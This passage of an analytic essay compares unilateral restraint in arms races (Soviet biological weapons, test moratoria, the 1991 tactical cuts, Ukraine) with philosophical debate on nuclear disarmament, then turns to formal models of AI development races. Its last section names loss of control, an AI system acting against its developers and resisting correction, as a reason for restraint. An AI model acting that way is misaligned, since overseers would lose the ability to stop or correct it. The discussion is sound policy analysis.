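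In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they knew little about the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Soviet biologists had persuaded their leaders that genetic engineering would produce new weapons, which would have been attractive whatever the United States did, so American restraint doesn't fully explain the Soviet expansion. But a treaty without inspectors made cheating easy, and the Soviets don't seem to have believed that the Americans had stopped. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention statements by Soviet biologists that they put speed ahead of safety partly because the United States might catch up.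 The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has reported that American intelligence may have encouraged Soviet suspicions by feeding Moscow false information about a secret programme. Sakharov had predicted much the same distrust if the Americans had given up the hydrogen bomb.

### The moratorium the United States did not join

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times. The United States conducted more than twenty tests in the meantime, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

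Reagan's officials refused, saying that the Soviets had hurried through a series of tests just before stopping, as they had in 1958, and that nobody could verify a complete ban. They also wanted to keep testing to check old warheads and develop new ones. In Oye's terms, this was at least partly deadlock, which a gesture can't resolve.

Gorbachev weakened one of the objections in 1986 by allowing private American scientists to set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, an intrusion that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. The House of Representatives voted that year to block most American tests, but gave way before a summit in October. So the moratorium had some influence in the United States, but not enough to change the government's policy.

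Gorbachev's first moratorium on nuclear tests stopped Soviet testing for almost nineteen months but didn't require the Soviet Union to give up any weapons. The United States did not stop testing in response. Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991. This time Congress imposed a temporary halt the following year, and the United States stopped after a test in September. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the American government had much less use for new warheads.

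### The warheads of 1991

The largest cuts came without a treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range ones intended for battlefields and for use at sea. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, his main steps were to eliminate all the ground-launched weapons, remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and cut the stockpile of nuclear bombs for aircraft by about two-thirds. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Yeltsin confirmed and slightly extended them in January 1992.

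Both leaders had reasons of their own. The Soviet Union was falling apart after a failed coup in August, and Bush and Soviet leaders both feared that Moscow would lose control of weapons scattered across the republics. An Azerbaijani opposition movement had already tried to seize some, and the Soviet military had begun to bring tactical weapons back from most of the republics before Bush spoke. Gorbachev also wanted to save money and improve his standing with Washington. Some of the Soviet withdrawal would therefore have happened anyway. The withdrawal of naval weapons and the number of weapons destroyed are better evidence that Bush's announcement made a difference.

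Sokov and Potter estimate that the two sides together cut at least 25,000 tactical weapons. NTI, an American non-profit organisation, gives perhaps 17,000. The lower figure may cover only the Soviet and Russian reduction, from almost 22,000 weapons in 1991 to about 5,000 in the early 2000s. American figures are firmer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016) reports that the total American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979 in four years, mostly because of the initiatives. The United States destroyed about 2,100 artillery shells and short-range missiles, most of which had been in Europe.

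The Russian total is uncertain because both countries put speed ahead of verification. They never exchanged starting figures or let inspectors check the cuts. Gorbachev had proposed a verifiable treaty, but the United States wasn't prepared to negotiate one. The two sides also understood "central storage", where some of the naval warheads were to go, differently. Americans meant places far from the bases where ships and aircraft operated, while Russians meant any store run by a particular department of the defence ministry, including some at naval bases.

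The United States finished its cuts in 2003, five years late. In 2004 Russia said it had cut 75% of the Soviet tactical weapons, which means little without a starting figure. Six months later it said it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives, yet Sokov and Potter think it completed the cuts two or three years after that. In 2018 the Russian foreign ministry described the initiatives as still "fully relevant".

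Critics in the United States consider the exchange a bad one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) published an article on the initiatives in a series titled "The Pernicious Effects of Arms Control on Extended Deterrence" (extended deterrence is the protection that American nuclear weapons offer to allies). The usual estimates are well over a thousand tactical weapons for Russia and about two hundred for the United States. But the Soviet Union had more to begin with, and it isn't obvious that the United States would be safer if both countries had kept thousands of warheads in Europe.

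American presidents later tried to repeat the method. In 2001 George W. Bush offered to cut long-range weapons by two-thirds without a formal agreement. Vladimir Putin matched the cut but wanted a treaty, and they settled on a very short one. In 2013 Barack Obama suggested that he and Putin jointly declare a further cut of about a third. Russia refused because it also wanted limits on missile defences and long-range conventional weapons.

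### States that gave up a nuclear option

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons soon after the Second World War, and by the late 1950s its scientists could probably have built some within a few years. It put off a decision, then signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and let the programme wind down. The bomb would have taken money from the rest of the armed forces, many Social Democrats opposed it, and some officers doubted that a small arsenal would help against the Soviet Union. Swedish leaders could also hope that the United States would intervene if the Soviets attacked. The Soviet Union gave up nothing in return. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Sweden applied to join NATO, seeking formal protection from other countries' nuclear weapons.

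South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Emery-Xu and colleagues say its programme put secrecy ahead of speed. South Africa assembled its first bomb in 1979 and had six by 1990. Its rivals didn't know how far it had got, so they had no reason to race it. The government dismantled the bombs in 1990 and 1991.

When South Africa decided to give up its nuclear weapons, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the threat that had justified the weapons was disappearing. President de Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation, and some historians suspect that he also didn't want to leave the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress. He didn't reveal the bombs until 1993. International inspectors had to work backwards from old production records to check that no uranium was missing, which they could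 do only because the government cooperated.

Ukraine is a harder case. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads and a larger number of tactical ones were on Ukrainian territory. The tactical warheads had gone to Russia by May 1992. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders but didn't promise to defend them. Ukraine also received money and nuclear fuel for its power stations. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia kept its own arsenal, seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022.

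People who think this proves Ukraine should have kept the weapons disagree with others about what it had. Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine had no factory for making warheads and would have struggled to maintain the ones it inherited, and most of the missiles were designed to reach North America rather than a neighbour. But Ukrainian engineers had built some of those missiles and, given time, might have worked out how to replace the controls. Russia might have attacked before they finished, and Western governments would probably have cut off aid to a new country with a collapsing economy.

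The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear force, because conventional weapons and Western promises would not deter Russia. Steven Miller replied in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* that trying to keep one would make Ukraine less safe. Mearsheimer's doubts about the promises look justified now, but they don't answer Miller's argument that getting from inherited warheads to a working deterrent would be dangerous. Ukraine gave up a chance to build a deterrent, and nobody can say with much confidence how good that chance was.

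### States give up what they value least

The cases compare as follows:

| Case | What the state gave up | Worth to its owner | Did the rival follow? | How could anyone tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | All tests, temporarily | Moderate | Yes, for nearly three years | Debris from tests in the air; underground tests uncertain |
| Kennedy, 1963 | Tests in the air | Low, since testing continued underground | Yes, by treaty within two months | Debris |
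| American biological weapons, 1969 | The weapons and the offensive programme | Low | No; it signed a treaty and cheated | Hardly at all until a defection in 1989 |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | All tests, temporarily | Moderate | No | Earthquake sensors, some on Soviet soil |
| Tactical weapons, 1991 | Thousands of warheads | Low and falling | Yes, within eight days | No inspections or starting figures |
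| Sweden, 1960s | An option to build | Uncertain | No | Treaty inspections |
| South Africa, 1990–91 | Six bombs | Low by then | It had no nuclear rival to follow | Inspectors, afterwards |
| Ukraine, 1994–96 | About 1,900 warheads it did not fully control | Disputed | No; Russia kept its arsenal and later invaded | Transfers to Russia |

None of these states gave up a working weapon that it thought essential to its survival. This creates a selection problem, because each government gave up only what it had decided it could do without. We therefore can't infer from their fairly good record what would happen if a state gave up something it badly needed.

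Governments choose such small steps because, as in the earlier signalling example, a leader who doubts that the rival will respond won't risk a large sacrifice. But a hostile state could also make a small sacrifice without losing much, so a suspicious rival has good reason to ignore it. Stopping tests just after completing a long series is one such step.

Selection also exaggerates how much rivals respond. If one side no longer wants a weapon, the other often doesn't either, for the same reasons. In 1991 the American and Soviet governments both wanted to bring scattered warheads under control. In Richardson's terms, each side's ambition g had fallen, so the arsenals would have shrunk even if neither side reacted to the other. Gorbachev twice declared nearly the same moratorium on nuclear tests. The United States refused to join in 1985 but stopped testing in 1992, mostly because its own need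 for tests had changed.

### Restraint that did not depend on the rival

How a state responds when its rival fails to follow helps show what it gained from its restraint. When the Soviets resumed testing in 1961, the United States resumed within about two weeks, since American leaders had wanted a moratorium only if it was mutual. The Soviet Union likewise resumed testing in 1987. But when Russia said in 2004 that it was no longer bound by the 1991 initiatives, the United States did not send artillery shells back to Germany, because it had little use for them whatever Russia did. By contrast, civilian officials at the Pentagon had insisted on keeping warheads for naval cruise missiles in storage, and the United States did not decide to retire those warheads until 2010.

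Biological weapons are the best test of giving up a weapon first, because the Soviet Union cheated about as thoroughly as a rival can. When Yeltsin admitted this in 1992, the United States didn't restart the programme Nixon had ended, but joined Britain in pressing Russia to open its laboratories to visits. If the US government had thought Nixon's decision was a mistake, it could have used the admission to justify reversing it.

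The decision rule explains why it had no reason to. Suppose the Soviet Union was certain to build germ weapons regardless of what the United States did. We then have to compare the harm from two germ arsenals with the harm from a Soviet one alone. A US arsenal would have added little deterrence, because the United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation. It would also have created more places from which a disease could escape or an insider could steal it. Even defensive research carries some of this risk. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army defence laboratory. Biological weapons therefore resemble Case B, in which abstaining alone is better than matching the rival.

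One serious reply is that a threat to answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons may not be believable if the attack is small or its source is unclear. This is true, but an American germ arsenal would have had the same weakness, since a government that doesn't know who attacked it can't retaliate with anything. Another is that Nixon might have traded the stocks for a treaty with inspections instead of giving them up first. This reply is stronger, because inspections could have exposed Biopreparat years earlier. But Soviet governments had resisted inspections of every kind for decades, and they probably wouldn't have accepted them in exchange for weapons the Americans plainly didn't value.

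The decision was safe because the United States kept its nuclear arsenal. A country that gave up its nuclear weapons while a rival kept its own would have no stronger weapon to rely on instead.

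## Was there a sound case for giving up nuclear weapons alone?

No government in full control of a nuclear arsenal has given it up while a nuclear-armed rival kept its own. In the 1980s several philosophers argued that the United States should do so. The best known was the American Douglas Lackey, who recalls in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* how the early Reagan years revived interest in nuclear weapons. He and his critics disagreed about how likely nuclear war was and what the Soviet Union would do to an America without the bomb. Both questions remain unsettled, as does whether the bomb has done more harm than good.

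### Has the bomb been a net harm?

The main argument that nuclear weapons have done good is that they prevented a third world war. As Weiner (2023) notes, histories of the Cold War often credit deterrence with keeping the superpowers from fighting each other directly, and the Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of American policy, credits it with a large fall in deaths from war. A government may start a conventional war in the hope of winning, but it is sure to lose if it provokes nuclear retaliation against its cities. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that leaders soon stop taking risks when they have to wonder whether they will lose two cities or ten.

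The political scientist John Mueller argued instead that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the peace, because the superpowers remembered the Second World War and were fairly content with how it had ended. Both explanations could be partly true, and nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons to find out how much each contributed.

Deterrence has also come close to failing. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. In 1995, after its radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket, Russia activated the briefcases its leaders carry for ordering a nuclear strike. Somebody caught the mistake each time, but that is reassuring only if somebody will catch every future mistake too.

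Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, suggests that the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War might have averaged 1% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one war would pass 50% after 69 years. Waltz mocked such calculations, pointing out that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had called it a "statistical fact" that someone would use nuclear weapons within ten years. Rendall replies that a few decades of peace are far too few to show what the risk was.

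The arithmetic supports Rendall. Two-sided nuclear war has been possible for 77 years, since the first Soviet test. If the yearly risk had been 5%, the chance of avoiding such a war for that long would have been only about 2%, so we can be fairly sure the risk was below 5%. But the chance would have been 46% at a yearly risk of 1% and 93% at 0.1%. That is only about a twofold difference, so the peace so far is weak evidence for the lower figure over the higher one.

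That uncertainty is large enough to change whether the bomb is a net harm. Suppose that without it the great powers would fight a war as deadly as the Second World War, killing 70 million people, once every fifty years on average, and that the bomb prevents all of these wars. It then saves an average of 1.4 million lives a year. Suppose also that a nuclear war would kill a billion people. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, the bomb kills an average of 10 million people a year and is clearly a net harm. If the chance is 0.1%, it kills an average of 1 million a year and is a modest net good. If Mueller is right that the peace would mostly have held anyway, the bomb is a net harm even at 0.1%.

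Rendall thinks the bomb isn't worth the risk even if the optimists are right that it keeps the peace. The optimists admit that the risk of war isn't zero, and many of them believe that states will always compete and sometimes fight. If so, deterrence will eventually break down. The bomb makes every generation before the resulting war safer, but people born afterwards inherit the ruins. Rendall thinks people would refuse this gamble if they didn't know whether they would be born in 1960, 2400 or 3700.

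The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that future generations would want liberty as well as life, so it may be right to run some risk to preserve free institutions for them. Rendall replies by asking whether the Crusaders would have had the right to risk a nuclear holocaust to keep Jerusalem Christian. Few people today would say yes, and the causes we would risk one for may look as odd in a thousand years as the Crusaders' cause does now.

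The weaker part of Rendall's argument is the claim that war must come eventually. This is true if the yearly risk stays the same, but not if it keeps falling. The physicist Richard Garwin calculated that if the risk started at 1% and fell by a fifth every year, the total for all time would be under 5%. Rendall reasonably calls a fall that fast optimistic. But even if the risk fell by only 2% a year, the total would be about 39%, which is terrible but far from certain.

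The world would therefore probably be better if nobody had invented nuclear weapons, especially if future people count. But that doesn't settle whether a nuclear power should give up its own arsenal, because disarming alone would leave its rival's weapons in existence. Rendall thinks relying on nuclear deterrence is wrong, but doubts that the states now doing so could safely stop.

### Lackey's fifteen-fold test

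Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics of the Bomb*, which describes how students respond to these arguments, summarizes the choice well. Keeping the weapons carries a smaller risk of a greater harm, all-out nuclear war, while giving them up carries a greater risk of a lesser harm, which in the 1980s meant Soviet domination.

Lackey tried to settle the matter by counting expected deaths in a 1982 article, *Missiles and Morals*. He restated the argument in *Immoral Risks* (Lackey, 1985), comparing the most likely kind of nuclear war under deterrence, in which both sides fire, with the most likely kind after American disarmament, in which only the Soviet Union can fire. He estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people.

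Let p₂ be the chance of a two-sided war if the United States keeps its weapons, and D₂ the number of people it would kill. Let p₁ be the chance of a one-sided attack if the United States disarms, and D₁ the number of people that would kill. Then:

- expected deaths under deterrence = p₂ × D₂
- expected deaths after disarming = p₁ × D₁

Deterrence costs fewer lives only if p₂ × D₂ is less than p₁ × D₁. Dividing both sides by p₂ × D₁ turns this into a condition on two ratios:

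- p₁ / p₂ > D₂ / D₁

Lackey put D₂ / D₁ at fifteen or more, so p₁ has to be more than fifteen times p₂. As he states the test, deterrence is better only if it makes a two-sided war less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack would be after disarmament. He didn't believe it did, and concluded that deterrence "stood condemned" on utilitarian grounds.

A ratio as high as fifteen is plausible for three reasons. A one-sided attack brings no retaliation, so the attacker's population survives. The attacker also has fewer targets. McMahan, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, points out that many Soviet missiles were meant for American missile silos and bomber bases, which would no longer be targets. Finally, a country using the bomb to force a surrender might stop after one or two cities.

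The test has the advantage that nobody needs to know either probability, only how they compare. Unfortunately, small differences in a small probability can reverse the answer. Suppose the chance of a one-sided attack after disarming is 20% over some period, and count the deaths in such an attack as 1 unit:

| Chance of two-sided war under deterrence | Expected deaths under deterrence | Expected deaths after disarming | Which costs fewer lives |
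|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.075 | 0.20 | Deterrence |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.20 | Deterrence |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.20 | Disarming |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.20 | Disarming |

The answer changes at about a 1.3% chance of war, but nobody in 1982 could tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, and nobody can now. The test is more useful at the extremes. If Rendall's figure of 1% a year was right, deterrence could pass the test only if a disarmed America would have faced more than a 15% chance of nuclear attack every year, and hardly anyone believed that.

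### The replies of Kavka and Hardin

Two critics answered Lackey in the same journal in 1983. One, the philosopher Gregory Kavka, had already written about the ethics of deterrence. He doubted that disarming would be as safe as Lackey thought, because the Soviet Union might attack an America without nuclear weapons, or coerce and dominate it.

Lackey's test, as he stated it, counts only deaths, so it leaves out the harms of coercion and domination. If nuclear threats alone made the United States surrender, nobody would die, and the surrender would count as no loss. Suppose that over some period the chance of a two-sided war under deterrence is 2% and the chance of a one-sided attack after disarming is 10%. Counting deaths alone, disarming is much better, with an expected loss of 0.10 against 0.30, where 1 is the loss from a one-sided attack. Now suppose that Soviet domination without an attack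 would be as bad as the attack itself. If disarming makes such domination 10% likely, disarming is still better, at 0.20. If it makes domination 30% likely, disarming is worse, at 0.40.

Lackey wrote in 1985 that he had considered nuclear blackmail in the original article and in a book, and that he stated the test in terms of lives because he thought lives mattered most.

McMahan argues that blackmail would be less tempting than it looks. Soviet threats would probably cause the United States to rearm and other countries to build their own bombs out of fear. Even if the United States surrendered, the Soviet Union would have to control a huge, distant country whose people were united in their hostility to communism. These are good reasons to doubt that the Soviet Union would attempt an occupation, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would make more limited demands. For example, a nuclear power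 could insist that its rival abandon an ally without having to govern the rival's people.

Kavka replied more generally that we shouldn't calculate expected deaths when we can't reliably estimate the probabilities. Under what he called the Disaster Avoidance Principle, people who can only rank the possible disasters by badness and likelihood should choose the option that minimises the chance of a disaster of any kind. He thought this favoured deterrence, because nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after disarming.

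McMahan found a gap in this argument. Each policy carries some risk of both disasters, so Kavka needs to compare totals. Suppose deterrence has a 5% chance of nuclear war and a 4% chance of Soviet domination, while disarming has a 1% chance of war and a 6% chance of domination. Kavka's premise is true, since war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarming, but the total risk is 9% under deterrence and 7% after disarming. Kavka would also have to show that domination under deterrence is no more likely than nuclear war after disarming. As McMahan notes, even keen supporters of deterrence had warned for years that small weaknesses in the American arsenal could let the Soviet Union force a surrender.

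A deeper problem is that people who follow the principle would accept a 5% chance of the end of civilisation to avoid a 6% chance of a foreign dictatorship. This is sensible if the two disasters are about equally bad, but if one is many times worse, that difference is the most reliable information they have, and they would be ignoring it.

The other critic, the political scientist Russell Hardin, compared unilateral disarmament with mutual disarmament. Disarming alone can be better than deterrence without being the best policy. Take the case in which the harm is 0.30 from deterrence and 0.20 from disarming alone, and suppose that an agreement by both sides to disarm would reduce it to 0.05. A government that disarms alone has no weapons left to trade for that agreement. One that keeps its weapons while it negotiates does better if its chance of getting the agreement is above 40%.

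But a government can claim to be negotiating for decades while the risk of war continues. Hardin's comparison supports deterrence only if an agreement is likely to come soon. McMahan also thought that the Soviet Union might reduce its arsenal after American disarmament even without an agreement, since it would have fewer targets and wouldn't want to look like the only militarist.

Lackey replied briefly to both critics in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983). By 1985 he hadn't softened his conclusion, and he had added an argument about who bears the risk. By his count, the five countries that practised deterrence (the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Britain and France) had 33% of the world's population. The other two-thirds hadn't chosen the policy and couldn't impose a similar risk in return, but they could also die in a nuclear war, perhaps because smoke from burning cities would block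 the sun and ruin harvests.

Lackey compared nuclear deterrence with driving, which also endangers bystanders. If smoke from a nuclear war killed 200 million people outside the United States, it would kill as many people as American drivers do in 10,000 years, at 20,000 road deaths a year. So deterrence puts bystanders at less risk than driving does only if it would cause such a war less than once in 10,000 years. He thought nobody could honestly believe that deterrence would last that long without a catastrophe.

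This is a strong argument against large arsenals, but it supports disarming alone only if disarming makes the world as a whole safer. If American disarmament led frightened allies to build their own bombs, bystanders might be in more danger. Lackey doubted that the allies relied on American protection as much as Americans supposed, pointing out that Britain and France had built their own forces. But this can count against him, since it suggests that countries unsure of American protection build their own bombs.

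### If everyone might die

The philosopher Jeff McMahan shared Lackey's conclusion but put more weight on people who don't yet exist. He argued that a large nuclear war would be a far greater evil than Soviet domination, both for people alive at the time and for later generations. He thought disarming would raise the chance of domination, but not by significantly more than it lowered the chance of such a war. Disarming would therefore be the better policy unless it had other very bad effects.

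McMahan uses an idea from Parfit to answer a common objection, that people living under a Soviet dictatorship could complain of being wronged, whereas nobody can be wronged by never being born because a nuclear war wiped out humanity. Soviet world domination would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. If their lives were worth living, the dictatorship would not have made them worse off, since without it they would never have existed. So if we have reason to spare later generations from dictatorship, it must be that it is better for the world to contain good lives than poor ones. McMahan thinks that anyone who cares about this should care even more that the world contains people.

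McMahan also argues that if bringing someone into a life of misery harms them, bringing someone into a life worth living must benefit them. Since most people think we have some reason to benefit others, he concludes that we have some reason to ensure that future people exist. This is more controversial, because it seems to imply that a huge population with barely tolerable lives could be better than a smaller and happier one. He tries to avoid this implication by saying that beyond a certain point no increase in numbers can make up for a fall in quality of life, though he admits that this is only a sketch.

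Even a small chance of extinction greatly increases the number of expected deaths. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the scientist Richard Turco estimated that if humanity lasts as long as a typical successful species, about a quadrillion people will have lived. If all of them count, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a nuclear war ends humanity amounts to a trillion expected deaths. Lackey's ratio of fifteen would then rise to many thousands.

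If that number is very large, a government should choose whichever policy is least likely to lead to an all-out war, almost regardless of anything else. McMahan thinks this policy is disarmament, because it would remove any reason for a Soviet first strike, prevent an accident from escalating and help to calm mutual fears. His critics think that a disarmed country might rearm in a panic, or that its allies would arm, and that the resulting arms races could be more dangerous than the existing standoff. The argument from extinction makes it more important to predict correctly, but it doesn't help to decide between these predictions.

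McMahan also says that his argument depends on the present risk of war being significant. If that risk is already very low, disarming can't reduce it by much, but can still greatly increase the chance of domination.

### Threatening to kill the innocent

Some philosophers thought deterrence was wrong however many lives it saved, because it involves threatening to kill millions of innocent people. As with the absolute prohibitions described earlier, p₁ and p₂ don't matter on this view.

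The argument starts from the claim that *using* nuclear weapons is wrong. Kenny (1985), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, argues that a country devastated by a nuclear attack would have no good reason to retaliate, because it would gain nothing and would be killing innocent people in revenge, which is immoral. Gerald Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions*, adds that even someone who holds all Soviet citizens partly responsible for their government can't say the same about people in other countries who would die from fallout. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, allows for possible exceptions, such as a limited strike on remote military bases, which might not be aimed at civilians and might conceivably be proportionate. But American deterrence relied on the fear of a much larger strike.

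The argument concludes that because using nuclear weapons is wrong, threatening to use them is wrong too. This step relies on what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious in ordinary life. A man who intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is about as bad as a murderer, even if the neighbour never does.

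Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, nevertheless argues that the principle is false. He imagines a defender in what he calls a special deterrent situation, which meets four conditions:

1. The defender probably has to intend to retaliate against innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack. Bluffing probably won't work, because the rival would find out.
2. The intention would very probably deter the attack.
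3. The harm from the attack and the harm from retaliation are both very large and roughly equal, or the harm from retaliation is smaller.
4. If the attack came anyway, it would be wrong to retaliate.

Kavka concludes that it is right to form the intention to retaliate, because doing so will probably save a vast number of lives and hurt nobody, though it would be wrong to carry it out. Unlike an angry man who wants to kill his neighbour if insulted, the defender has no wish to retaliate and forms the intention only to prevent an attack.

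Kavka also concludes, more strangely, that a good and rational person couldn't form this intention. Such a person would know they would have decisive reasons not to retaliate, and nobody can rationally intend to do something they know they will have decisive reasons not to do. If deterrence requires a real intention to retaliate, a virtuous government would have to make itself less virtuous or give the decision to people who would take revenge.

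James Sterba, another philosopher in the debate, considers whether leaders could justify bluffing about retaliation instead of really threatening it. But thousands of officers would still have to train to launch the missiles, and most of them couldn't know that it was a bluff. Kavka also thought that a bluff by a large organisation would probably leak.

Kavka's paradox is a good reason to doubt that a threat must be wrong whenever carrying it out would be wrong, but it is less clear that the paradox justifies nuclear deterrence. If a two-sided war would kill fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack, as Lackey estimated, retaliation might do far more harm than the attack it was meant to prevent, and the third condition would fail. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka later replaced that condition with a requirement that a rational utilitarian assessment substantially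 favour having the intention. This fixes the definition, but anyone who uses the paradox to defend deterrence must then first show that Lackey was wrong about the probabilities.

Kavka also assumed, to satisfy people with strict moral rules, that forming the intention carries only a small risk of killing the innocent. This may be true for a single year, but a risk of 1% a year is no longer small when the policy lasts for most of a century.

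### Disarming and never having armed

McMahan and Rendall draw opposite conclusions from the fact that a disarmed country still knows how to make the bomb. McMahan sees this as an advantage, since a rival would hesitate to attack or blackmail a country that could rearm. Rendall, who is discussing an agreement by both sides to disarm, worries that the two rivals might race to rebuild in a crisis. Their arrangements for controlling the new weapons would be hastily made, and whichever side was ahead might attack before the other caught up. If only one side disarms, it can't win the race, but its rival could still have a motive to strike before it finished rearming.

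Both effects are real, and which is stronger probably depends on how long rearming would take. If it would take a few weeks, the rival can't be sure of finishing its attack or blackmail in time, but a year would give it plenty of time and a clear reason to act.

Rendall therefore gives different advice to different states. He thinks those that have never had nuclear weapons shouldn't build them, even if this makes conquest or blackmail more likely. Those that have them should cut their arsenals to perhaps 200 warheads each rather than disarm completely, because they can't trust themselves not to rearm. For example, he thinks Pakistan ought to disarm and accept defeat in a war with India rather than rebuild the bomb. But he thinks it would surely try to rebuild, and a scramble to do so during a war could be worse than having kept a few weapons all along.

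A state that never armed avoids most of this danger. It has no hidden warheads for its rival to worry about and no experienced bomb designers to recall, and its allies have never depended on its arsenal. It also doesn't prompt its rivals to build a bomb the way new nuclear powers often have.

Still, people living in such a state would have to sacrifice a lot to follow Rendall's advice. He suggested in 2007 that Iran could follow Libya, which had given up its weapons programme a few years earlier to improve relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow the Libyan government. He also wrote that Ukraine might have discouraged a Russian attack by keeping its nuclear weapons, but would then have lost Kyiv in some later nuclear war. Ukrainians have since suffered from not having a deterrent, while the benefit would go mostly to people not yet born. Rendall makes a possible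 exception for a country whose enemies intend genocide, since it may have no later generations to protect if it loses.

McMahan's proposal for existing nuclear powers is close to Rendall's, though McMahan saw it as a possible step towards complete disarmament. The United States could first unilaterally reduce its arsenal to the smallest force that could survive an attack and retaliate. The Soviet response would show how the Soviet Union might react to complete disarmament, and the United States would still have a deterrent if the response was bad. This is better than guessing p₁, though a rival's response to a smaller arsenal is weak evidence of how it would treat a country with none.

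The difference between disarming and never having armed may shrink with time. Weapons designers learn much of what they know from practice rather than documents, and Rendall mentions research suggesting that states could lose this knowledge. After several decades without making warheads, a country might need years to build one again. Its rivals would then have less reason to fear that it would suddenly rearm, but the country would first have to get through those decades.

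## Does the danger of advanced AI give each side its own reason to stop?

Superintelligence could harm its builder directly, whereas nuclear weapons endanger their owner mainly through what a rival might do in response. The direct harm would come from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. If winning the race has a good chance of killing the winner, each side may have a reason to hold back even if it cares nothing for the rest of humanity.

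Several researchers have built formal models to find out when the danger of advanced AI gives each side its own reason to stop. Most of the models support holding back if the rival does the same, provided the risk is high enough. Holding back while the rival builds is much harder to justify, and the models that seem to justify it rely on assumptions that are easy to miss.

### Trading safety for speed

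*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

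A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities vary randomly between 0 and μ, so when μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when:

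- s = μ / (e × n)

If this exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity means less safety. The next table shows the chance of disaster under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ set at 2.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
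| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is usually more dangerous when capabilities are public, because the leading team can see how close the next one is and takes only as much care as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. At low enmity and low μ, however, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

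In this model, it is dangerous for rivals to know who is ahead. That isn't a reason to hide whether they are building at all, which both sides need to know in a stag hunt.

Every team in the model is trying to build advanced AI, so the model can't be used to decide whether a team should stop. It also assumes that no disaster is worse than a rival's victory at maximum enmity. That assumption is strange if the disaster is human extinction, and most of the later arguments for restraint come from dropping it.

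### If the winner may be the AI

In AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace compares three games. In her arms race, building costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. In her "suicide race", everyone loses 10 if anyone builds. In the third game there is a 50% chance of this destruction, and otherwise the ordinary arms race continues. These are one side's expected payoffs:

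| Game | Neither builds | It alone builds | Both build | It alone holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −1 | −10 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −11 | −10 |
| 50% chance of destruction | 0 | −1 | −6 | −10 |

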